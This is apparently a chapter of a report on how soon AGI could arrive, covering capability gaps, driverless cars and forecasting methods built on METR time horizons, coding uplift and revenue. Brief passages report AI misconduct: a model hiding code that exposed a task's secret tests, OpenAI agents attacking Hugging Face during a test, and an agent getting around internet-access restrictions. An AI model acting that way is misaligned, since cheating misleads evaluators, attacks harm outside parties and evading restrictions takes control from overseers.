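The best AI systems still fail on most of the Remote Labor Index projects, and the reason they fail affects how soon AGI could arrive. The next models may make fewer careless mistakes, but if today's systems lack an ability altogether, someone may first have to invent a way to train it. People who expect a long wait usually point to at least one of five gaps: learning on the job, working reliably through long chains of steps, handling new situations after few examples, exercising judgment, and acting in the physical world.

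### Learning on the job

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience. After six months, a good employee knows the firm's habits, their manager's taste and which of their mistakes to watch for. A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally stop adjusting them before they release the model, and from then on it can learn only from its context, the text available to it during a session.

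In a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argued against a very early date for general AI because models don't retain what they learn from working with a user. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated them five out of ten at it. His main complaint was that they never got better. If he rewrote a bad paragraph in an essay they were drafting together, the model's next suggestions improved, but by the following session it had lost whatever it had learned about his taste. Users can write better instructions, but Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one attempt and giving the next pupil notes on what went wrong.

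Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, described the same gap in February 2026. He said models are largely "frozen" after training and also lack long-term planning and consistency (Gaurav, 2026). In an interview with CMSWire, he said AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs, perhaps in continual learning and memory. This is expert opinion, and most benchmarks can't measure the gap because they start every task afresh, so a system loses no points for learning nothing from the previous one.

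Long contexts may be a partial substitute. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel compared the two kinds of memory in Meta's Llama 3. The model's weights hold about 0.07 bits for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, while its working memory holds about 320 kilobytes for each token in the context, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led self-driving at Tesla, likened what the weights hold to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. This is why a model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its context.

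A context can't hold everything, because at 320 kilobytes a token, a million tokens would fill 320 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore have the model summarise older material. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that this can work well over the length of a game, but a summary of months of work has to leave out far more. Patel found that the coding tool Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary had dropped the reason for it.

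Developers could also retrain their models more often. In a reply to Patel's essay, an *AI 2027* co-author suggested adding a training run on recent on-the-job data every week, and eventually every day, until someone finds a more elegant method. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that people, too, learn mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly how reinforcement learning works. He thinks AI differs from people here only in degree, because it learns less from each experience and is worse at telling whether it has done well.

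Frequent retraining should work better for knowledge that many employers share than for knowledge that only one has. If 10,000 copies of a model work as accountants for a week, they gather almost 200 years of experience, and their successor can learn from all of it even if it learns slowly. But pooling experience doesn't help much with local knowledge. Patel's human editors learned what suits one show and its audience, and no other copy of the model is gathering evidence about that. There, AI would still have to rely on its context and notes, or learn from much less data.

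Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. By December 2025 he expected developers to release something they called continual learning within a year, but he wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* also quotes his argument that developers' spending on training models in advance to use a browser or Excel would be pointless if models could soon learn such things for themselves. This is weak evidence, because a company with products to sell this year would pay for that training even if it expected continual learning the year after.

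### Long chains of steps

A system that gets each step of a job right 99% of the time can still fail most long jobs. If every step has to be right and the errors are independent, its chance of completing a 100-step job is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. It is more likely to fail than succeed once the job has 69 steps.

If a system makes an error on one step in a hundred but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to about 90%.

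| Share of errors the system repairs | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

If a system's rate of unrepaired errors falls tenfold, it can take on a job ten times as long with the same chance of success. How many errors it can repair depends on the work. A programmer's tests can expose a faulty line within seconds, but a wrong assumption in a business plan may go unnoticed for a year. Some mistakes, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong client, can't be undone.

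METR's results suggest that compounding errors aren't the main reason AI systems fail on long tasks. If a system had a constant chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 80% time horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. The same assumption predicts 32% success on eight-hour tasks, where METR's curve gives about 43%. The model therefore did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant error rate would imply. Both horizons are uncertain, but GPT-5's results support the same conclusion, since it always failed on some tasks near its horizon and always succeeded on others. Much apparent unreliability may be a lack of abilities that particular tasks need.

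Drawing on experience, Karpathy describes the work of making a system reliable as a "march of nines." A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and he says each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes as much work as the one before. He estimates that his team got through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla.

His rule is less pessimistic than it sounds. In a simple model where errors are independent, each added nine of reliability lets a system complete a chain of steps ten times as long. Adding nines at a steady rate would therefore make task length grow exponentially, as METR has found it does. At METR's rate since 2023, a tenfold gain takes about 14 months, while Tesla needed about two years for each nine. But METR's tasks have clear answers and are harmless to fail, whereas a car has to deal with whatever turns up on the road.

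### What driverless cars show

Karpathy bases his case for slow progress largely on self-driving cars. In 1986 Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a truck that drove itself, and around 2014 a car from the company now called Waymo gave Karpathy a faultless ride around Palo Alto. In October 2025 he still thought self-driving was nowhere near done, because the services had few cars and poor economics. They also relied on remote staff to do part of the driver's job out of passengers' sight, though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system.

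Waymo has since grown from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and it now operates in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. By the end of June its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The company produces these figures itself. It compares its cars with human crash rates on surface streets, so the figures can't show how safe the cars are on freeways.

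Freeways have been much harder. Waymo began driverless freeway service in California in November 2025, paused it in May 2026 after cars had tried to drive through construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June, and resumed service in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California barred the company from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere else too. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the company had already taken corrective action after the incidents in May.

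Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog post from around 2023, lists construction and police directing traffic among difficult situations. Even a falling error rate may not be enough as a service grows. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, yet its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year because more cars were on the road. The economics are also still in doubt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

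About ten years passed between Karpathy's faultless ride and a service with 50,000 rides a week, and two and a half years later the cars still do not handle construction zones safely. In the interview, Patel raised several reasons why this timeline may not apply to office work. Developers of driverless cars spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models already have to some degree. Another copy of a model also costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed about the cost but doubted that models have as much common sense as people think. He added that a mistake in important software can do as much harm as a crash, because it may expose the personal data of millions of people.

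Most office work is more forgiving than driving, since a colleague can often catch a mistake before it matters. The self-driving precedent therefore probably overstates how long AI will take to do that work. But the FRI panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including air traffic control, where extremely high reliability is essential. Forecasts that use this definition still need to account for self-driving, even if AI is doing most office jobs well before it meets the definition.

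### New situations and few examples

Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from each example. People are very good at this. A person who read 50,000 words a day would need more than half a million years to get through the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3, yet people learn to speak, reason and do a job from a tiny fraction of that. Critics of language models suspect that systems that need so much data will fail at tasks for which there is little of it.

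François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a model that has practised everything could be highly skilled without being very intelligent. The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks become unreliable on cases unlike their training data. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of those networks, doubts that a system can learn how the world works mainly by predicting text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is closer to the field's mainstream, but he told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

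ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct test of this in 2026, because a player has to discover the rules and the goal of each game. GPT-6 Astra does well at it and, with better memory, usually needs fewer moves than the median person. A system that could only repeat its training could hardly do that. The result doesn't refute Chollet's point, because the move count leaves out the enormous amount of training that came before the game. But the date of AGI depends more on what a system can do than on how much data it needed to learn it.

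A lack of data is still a hurdle for work that has left little record. Patel's example is using a computer the way an office worker does, with a mouse, several websites and a lot of email. The internet is full of finished text but has few recordings of people doing this. Practice is also slow. If a task takes two hours, the model has to work for two hours before it gets any sign of whether it succeeded, and processing images of the screen means each attempt takes more compute.

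Greenblatt expects developers to work around the problem rather than solve it. They can build practice environments, use far more computing power on each lesson, and train one model on more experience than any person could have. He thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people do on the job. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs will soon use 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. If AI could learn as much from each operation as a person does, it would far exceed human ability almost at once. On this view, AGI doesn't require human-level sample efficiency.

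His argument is convincing for occupations where developers can build good practice environments, but less so for managing a team through a crisis, because a realistic simulation would need realistic people. The ARC result adds little support for it there, because ARC's games are much tidier than a real crisis.

### Judgment without a quick check

Research taste is the best-studied example of a broader ability to choose well when nobody can check the choice soon. This ability is hard to teach because the results come late and are hard to interpret. A researcher who picks a bad project may not find out for years, and never learns what the rejected projects would have produced.

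Karpathy's career shows how slow the feedback can be. In OpenAI's early years, much of the field was training AI on games, which he now considers a misstep. He preferred a project called Universe, in which an agent used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. That failed too, because an agent pressing keys more or less at random almost never earned a reward it could learn from. Companies are now building such agents successfully on top of language models. His idea was good but too early, and the field took years to find out why.

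Erdil (2025), then at Epoch AI, concludes in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that a researcher's job is much harder to automate than it looks. He argues that people who expect this automation soon think mainly of writing code and reasoning about results, and leave out the messy detail of a real workplace. He therefore doesn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate than remote work in general.

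The most relevant evidence from 2026 is METR's finding that none of the evaluations its models designed were useful. AI has done far better on research problems that people had already chosen. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing in about three days. The result is impressive evidence of problem-solving, but people had already judged the question worth asking and mathematicians can check a proof, so it provides little evidence about AI's taste in choosing problems.

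AI might make up for poor research taste by running more experiments. Suppose an expert's experiments succeed one time in five and an AI's one time in fifty. The AI can match the expert by running ten times as many, which is easy if each takes a minute on a single chip. But if each needs a large share of a company's computing power, the AI's research would go ten times more slowly than the expert's. Taste therefore matters most in the compute-heavy experiments used to decide how to train the next large model.

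Developers may also be able to train part of this ability. Predicting results is a large part of choosing experiments, and developers can use their records of thousands of past experiments to check a model's predictions about which of two would work better. But this only covers questions someone has already thought to ask, and a model that trains against its own judgment of quality may learn to exploit flaws in that judgment. Greenblatt names that weakness as one of the two main ways AI still learns less well than people.

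### Physical action and Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec and others noticed that computers were good at much of what people find difficult, such as arithmetic and chess, but bad at things a small child does without thinking, such as recognising a cup and picking it up. The usual explanation for this, known as Moravec's paradox, is that animals have been evolving to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, while people have reasoned formally for only a tiny part of that time. Karpathy gives the example of a zebra, which can run within minutes of being born because most of the ability is already in place.

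Physical skill is irrelevant to the FRI panel's definition of AGI, to full automation of remote work and to AI Futures Project's milestones. It matters for the survey questions about machines that outperform people at every task or automate all labour, which is one plausible reason the dates for full automation are so late. But perception matters under nearly every definition, because remote workers have to read screens, charts and video.

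Erdil applies the paradox beyond robotics. He thinks AI will soon become far faster and cheaper than people mainly at tasks the brain does badly, although people often assume this will happen with any task AI can do. By his estimates, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that OpenAI's Deep Research does. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that evolution has prepared us for better, until AI needs at least as much computation as the people it replaces.

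He therefore compares the world's chips with its brains. He assumes a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. By the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹, equal to four million brains. If chip prices keep falling on trend and the world spends 10 trillion dollars a year on computing, he calculates that in 20 years total capacity will reach about 10²⁶ operations per second, roughly ten times that of all human brains. He considers 20 years a reasonable default estimate for when AI work overtakes human work in economic importance.

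Automating remote work would take fewer chips than matching all human brains. Suppose half a billion people have jobs they could do remotely, and each works about a quarter of the hours in a year. At any moment, about 125 million brains are then doing remote work. To match them, the world would need about 30 times the chips of 2024, compared with 2,000 times for all eight billion people. Erdil's estimate for a single brain could also easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

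His argument also depends on how the milestone is defined. Some definitions require only that AI be able to do each remote job, and a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent that. A shortage matters more under the FRI definition, which includes a price limit that AI could exceed if it needs enormous amounts of computation for ordinary office tasks.

### Why a hurdle need not mean a long wait

Whether AI lacks an ability and how long it will lack it are separate questions, though people often treat evidence about the first as evidence about the second. The replies to Patel's essay illustrate the difference. The *AI 2027* author agreed that AI needed to learn continually but expected it to do so by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did. Greenblatt thought other weaknesses held AI back more in most jobs, yet his median date for dramatic change was about 2032, close to Patel's.

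A hurdle would take decades to clear only if workarounds such as notes and frequent retraining fell short and larger versions of current systems still didn't acquire the missing ability. Developers would then need a new training method. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suspected that continual learning was now mostly a matter of practicality and cost, and that companies would work on it harder if their current approach stopped yielding results. Another reader answered that developers can't turn a model trained by imitation into a continual learner afterwards and would have to train for continual learning from the start. If the second reader is right, the hurdle is much higher, but the wait still depends on how soon someone makes the new method work.

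The last major change of method took less than two years. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, the year after GPT-4, and Second Thoughts points out that its long chains of reasoning came from a new approach to training rather than greater scale. Patel considers this pace slow for an idea that seems simple in hindsight, and expects harder problems to take longer. Even so, one new method at the same pace would delay AGI by a few years. A delay of several decades would require many such methods, one after another, or a problem that takes researchers far longer to solve than reasoning did.

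Karpathy based his estimate of a decade on experience rather than on any such count. When Patel asked why he had not said one year or fifty, he replied that the problems seemed solvable but difficult, and that after about 15 years of watching predictions in the field, a decade felt right.

*The AI Progress Paradox* gives a reason to expect problems to appear one after another. Engineers can't learn how a car handles debris until it can stay in its lane, and they won't meet many emergency scenes until it can drive past debris. Nobody the author knew of had foreseen that people would disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. If general intelligence is like driving, the list of five hurdles is probably incomplete, and some of the missing ones will appear only after these have been overcome. But the post also describes problems that turned out to be easier than expected.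 People once thought a machine would have to master thinking to play chess, but it needed much less.

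## How a remaining gap is turned into years

Karpathy based his estimate of a decade on his feel for the field, but other forecasters calculate their dates. They choose a quantity that has grown steadily, decide how high it must go before AI reaches a given milestone, and work out how long that growth will take. The best-documented calculations come from AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*. Its calculations have used METR's time horizon, a list of gaps between a benchmark and real work, and the speed-up that programmers get from AI.

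### Extending the time horizon

If the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, the wait is

months = log₂(required horizon / current horizon) × months per doubling

The number of doublings still to come is the base-2 logarithm of the required horizon divided by the current one. For example, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. If AI needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, the required horizon is 645 times the current one, or 9.3 doublings away.

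| Time per doubling | Months to 2,000 hours | Date, counting from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 37 | May 2029 |
| 7 months | 65 | September 2031 |
| 4 months at first, then 10% less each time | 25 | May 2028 |
| 4 months at first, then 10% more each time | 57 | January 2031 |

The choice of 2,000 hours is arbitrary, and developers have released stronger models since the spring, so the dates only show how the method works.

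The choice between a doubling time of four months and one of seven depends on how much past data is included. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives 196 days, about seven months, for the whole series from GPT-2 onwards, but only 89 days for models released since 2024. The post *METR Time Horizons* also gives a recent doubling time of about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, and describes a return to seven months by the end of 2026 as an alternative. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Estimates for recent years depend on a handful of models, so a single strong release can change them a lot.

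The required horizon is even less certain. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, estimates it for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. Jurkovic's central guess was a month and a half. Lifland's was ten years, because he allowed for METR's tasks being tidier than real ones. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

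The top of Lifland's range is 14,400 times the bottom, but the wait depends on the logarithm of the horizon. The difference is less than 14 doublings, which take under five years at four months each and about eight years at seven. It is hard to get a delay of several decades from this method. The 9.3 doublings in the example would take 25 years only if they averaged 32 months each. Someone who expects such a long wait must think that growth will slow greatly, or that a long horizon on tasks like METR's isn't enough for AGI.

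Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* suggests that AI may improve more slowly at some kinds of work than at software, just as the price of wind turbines falls more slowly than the price of transistors as production grows. If a skill that AGI requires needed the same 9.3 doublings but each took two years, it would take almost 19 years to get there.

METR's measurements become less certain as models approach the limits of the task set. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR progress report, February 2026), so a horizon of 2,000 hours is at least 250 times the length of most tasks behind the trend. In March 2026 METR warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting a modelling mistake had just lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran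 from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model had concealed code in its submissions that revealed a task's secret tests, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness.

Errors in the starting point do fairly little harm to a forecast. At four months per doubling, a 20% error changes the date by less than six weeks, and even the full range from 5 to 66 hours shifts it by only 15 months. An error in the doubling time is more serious because it affects every doubling. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in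 every version. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether METR had used stronger programmers to time the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they really are, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart implies.

The trend has also held so far on longer tasks, some of which METR added in its November update. Newsroom America reports that certain abilities are still improving exponentially, although Kinniment and colleagues say the models' capabilities are getting harder to measure.

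Data from real work give a much lower starting point. Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Starting from 16 minutes instead of 3.1 hours adds three and a half doublings, or 14 months if each takes four months. He also finds that the OpenAI figure has grown slowly, which is a bigger problem for forecasts that general AI will arrive early. But growth looks faster at a lower success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October 35% of those that would take four to eight. At either success rate, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Part of the gain may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

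### When each doubling comes sooner

Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland gave this a 45% chance, the same as for steady doubling, and Jurkovic gave it 40%. They argued that, for people at least, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one day to two. Someone who can plan a month's work and correct their own mistakes already has most of the skills needed for two months. They also cited the faster doubling in 2024 and 2025, but noted that it was based on few data points.

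In their superexponential curve, every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4 months, the next ones take 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, when the horizon becomes infinite. An infinite horizon can make sense, because a system that did every part of a job at least as well as a person might manage tasks of any length. But the 40 months depend only on the first doubling time and the 10%, not on where the horizon starts. If the best AI system in spring 2026 could do only one-second tasks, this curve would still put it at 2,000 hours in about 36 months, 11 months later than a system starting at 3.1 hours.

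Critics of the *AI 2027* forecast concentrated on this curve. It builds in an early date, so evidence about current AI abilities hardly affects the result. Many other superexponential curves would fit the data about as well. The original simulations also used exactly 10% every time, ignoring uncertainty in that number, though Lifland later allowed it to vary. He had already revised the model in May 2025 after feedback, which moved his median for a superhuman coder under this method from 2027 to 2029, and the late end of his 80% range from 2039 to 2052.

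In its first year, the superexponential curve in *AI 2027* rose faster than measured progress. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a reader replying to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the model's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the curve reached four hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. But Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on METR's enlarged task set the following spring, so the curve may have been wrong by months rather than years.

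### Adding up the gaps

A second method in *Timelines Forecast*, "benchmarks and gaps", is meant to account for the work that a benchmark leaves out. It starts from RE-Bench, a METR set of AI research tasks such as writing training scripts and making code run faster. The tasks have numerical scores, and METR tested people on them for up to eight hours.

1. Estimate when AI will saturate RE-Bench. The forecasters set the bar at a score of 1.5, roughly the average of the best human results. The median person scored 0.66 in eight hours. An S-shaped curve through past AI scores reached 1.5 some time in 2026, and each forecaster then chose a range of dates.
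2. List what a system at that level would still lack compared with a superhuman coder.
3. Estimate how many months of progress each gap represents at the pace of 2024, and add them up.
4. Shorten the total to allow for AI's help with research along the way, then adjust for practical delays and for the time between a system's internal use and its release.

The table gives the central estimates for step 3, in months. FutureSearch is a forecasting company, and its column combines the answers of two professional forecasters.

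| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that affect one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything missing from the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
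| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are somewhat lower than the median totals, because each estimate has a long upper tail. Lifland's 80% range for the month-long tasks alone was 2 to 144 months. After all the steps, the median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. For Lifland and FutureSearch, the 80% range extended past 2050.

The forecasters disagree most about work with vague goals and no ready-made tests, where FutureSearch expected a wait six times as long as Jurkovic did. This gap is close to the hurdle of making judgments that can't be checked quickly, and there was little evidence to settle the disagreement. Lifland and Jurkovic based their figures partly on how much AI scores on RE-Bench fell when a system could no longer make several attempts and keep the best. They said they had better data for long tasks and for cost than for the other gaps,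 which they estimated much less rigorously.

The method also depends on time horizons more than it appears to. To estimate the gap for month-long tasks, Lifland and Jurkovic used the same doubling times and superexponential curve as before. This is the largest gap in the table for both of them, so the objections to the curve apply here too.

Another objection, based on driverless cars, is that new gaps appear once engineers have closed the known ones. Lifland's forecast allows 5.5 months for this, about a seventh of the 37 months for the gaps on his list. Suppose each round of gaps, once closed, reveals another that takes half as long. The 37 months then become 74. If each new round takes 90% as long as the one before, the total is 370 months, or about 31 years. Nobody has measured this proportion for AI, and it is one of the few assumptions in these calculations where a moderate change turns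 a few years into decades.

Lifland's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his overall median was 2030 because he also allowed for unknown problems. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate.

### Growth in speed-up and revenue

By then AI Futures Project had stopped relying on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it's unclear which finite horizon, if any, would correspond to Automated Coder, the milestone at which a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI coding tools. They added two other ways to estimate how capable AI must become, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

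Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the useful quantity is uplift minus 1, the extra speed. If the extra speed doubles at regular intervals, the wait is

months = log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)) × months per doubling

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

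This method doesn't require choosing between a month and 1,200 years, but programmers' current uplift is hard to measure. METR measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 in an experiment, which is probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. It would take 33 months starting from 1.2 and 13 months starting from 4.

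The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which the average speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra speed, beyond the normal rate of 1, therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to three and a half months because the later survey followed the release of Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to researchers who thought progress was slower.

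Employees probably overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. If they always overestimate it by the same factor, the estimated doubling time is still right, though the estimated current speedup is too high. But if that factor has grown with each new model, the estimated doubling time is also too short.

In AI Futures Project's more complicated full model, AI takes over coding tasks along an S-shaped curve, and its help with research makes later doublings faster. Kokotajlo's August median for Automated Coder was November 2027, six months before the simple formula's date.

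In the revenue method, the forecasters extrapolate how the leading AI developer's annualised revenue relates to its model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then guess what the revenue would be when a company reaches Automated Coder. Suppose that figure is a trillion dollars. Reuters reported revenue of 65 billion dollars for Anthropic in July 2026. Starting from there, revenue would reach a trillion in about 18 months if it grew sixfold each year, and in almost four years if it doubled each year.

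Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. Three more years at that rate would bring it to 65 trillion dollars, about half of the world's current annual output. The forecasters therefore expect growth to slow, and they use a current rate of five to seven times a year. One commenter on the AI Futures Project blog trusts extrapolating from revenue least of the methods, arguing that much of the revenue comes from trial projects and from spending commitments that AI suppliers themselves finance, so it can rise without any improvement in the models. Another commenter notes that competition could hold revenue down even if the models became far more capable.

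All the methods gave Kokotajlo roughly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the numbers for each method, so a large difference would have been surprising. He and his colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. The methods also use the same forecast of how fast computing power and software will improve. If that forecast is too optimistic, all the dates are too early.

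### Chips, power and money

AI Futures Project measures progress in effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its software. In its model, every tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and better software adds further points. In August 2026, together they were adding about 15 points a year. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so at 15 points a year the horizon doubles about every four months.

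If growth in computing power supplied half of those points and then stopped, the horizon would double every eight months, and the 9.3 doublings in the earlier example would take 75 months instead of 37. Software would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. If the rate of software progress also fell by half, the same doublings would take more than 12 years.

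Computing power can't keep growing quickly for very long. Greenblatt estimates that the largest training runs will soon use about 10²⁷ operations. If they grew fourfold a year, they would reach 10³⁰ in five years. To finish such a run in 100 days, a company would need about 29 times the computing power of all the data-centre chips Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024, as Erdil counted them. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second and draws 0.7 kilowatts. A run on these chips would need about 80 gigawatts, the output of some 80 large nuclear reactors. Newer chips need less electricity for the same work, but real training also uses power for cooling and never keeps every chip fully busy.

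The cost of a training run would also rise quickly. Suppose a large run now costs a billion dollars and chips deliver 40% more computing power per dollar each year. If the computing power used in a run grew fourfold each year, one run would cost about 190 billion dollars after five years. Investors would pay for that only if they expected revenue to keep growing rapidly.

The growth in computing power is likely to slow within years rather than decades. If AI hasn't reached general ability by then, the remaining progress could take much longer. This helps explain how someone can expect a milestone soon and still think it may be very far off. In August 2026 Lifland's median for Automated Coder was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. The model also assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms, which he thinks is somewhat optimistic where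 developers can't rely on AI-generated data.

Researchers disagree about how much recent progress has depended on spending. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration in AI. Infobae reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on. A tighter budget could undo much of the recent gain in speed if the economists are right, but if METR is right, progress could continue at a good pace for a while even if spending levelled off.

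### Training on longer tasks

Reinforcement learning needs more computation as tasks get longer. When a program marks an attempt as a pass or a fail, the mark carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took a minute or a month. A 2,000-hour task is 645 times as long as a 3.1-hour task, so a developer may need hundreds of times as much computation to get the same bit.

Waiting for results also slows training. In METR's early data, AI systems worked about five times as fast as people. At that speed, one attempt at a 2,000-hour task would take 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. A developer can run thousands of attempts at once, but if training needs 100 rounds, each building on the last, it would take more than four and a half years.

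Developers can grade intermediate stages, use faster chips, or train on shorter tasks and hope the skills carry over to longer ones. The argument for superexponential growth depends on skills carrying over. If they do, nobody has to train a model on year-long tasks, and each doubling may well be easier than the last. If they don't, doublings should take longer and longer, as in the 57-month example.

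Using the models is becoming expensive too. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day, about twice as much as a month earlier. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000 a year for the median researcher and $5.75 million for someone at the $23,000 level. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, and prices for a given ability tend to fall. But a definition of AGI with a price limit, such as the FRI panel's, could still go unmet for some time after AI can do the work.

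### Deliberate pauses

Companies and governments can also slow AI development on purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access.

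These pauses had little visible effect on the trend. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi, in *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model. A short pause at one company delays the most advanced AI only if its rivals pause too. Even a complete halt adds little more than its own length to the timeline if progress then resumes at the old rate. A lasting limit on the pace has a much larger effect. If every developer had to progress half as fast, the 37 months in the example would become almost 75.

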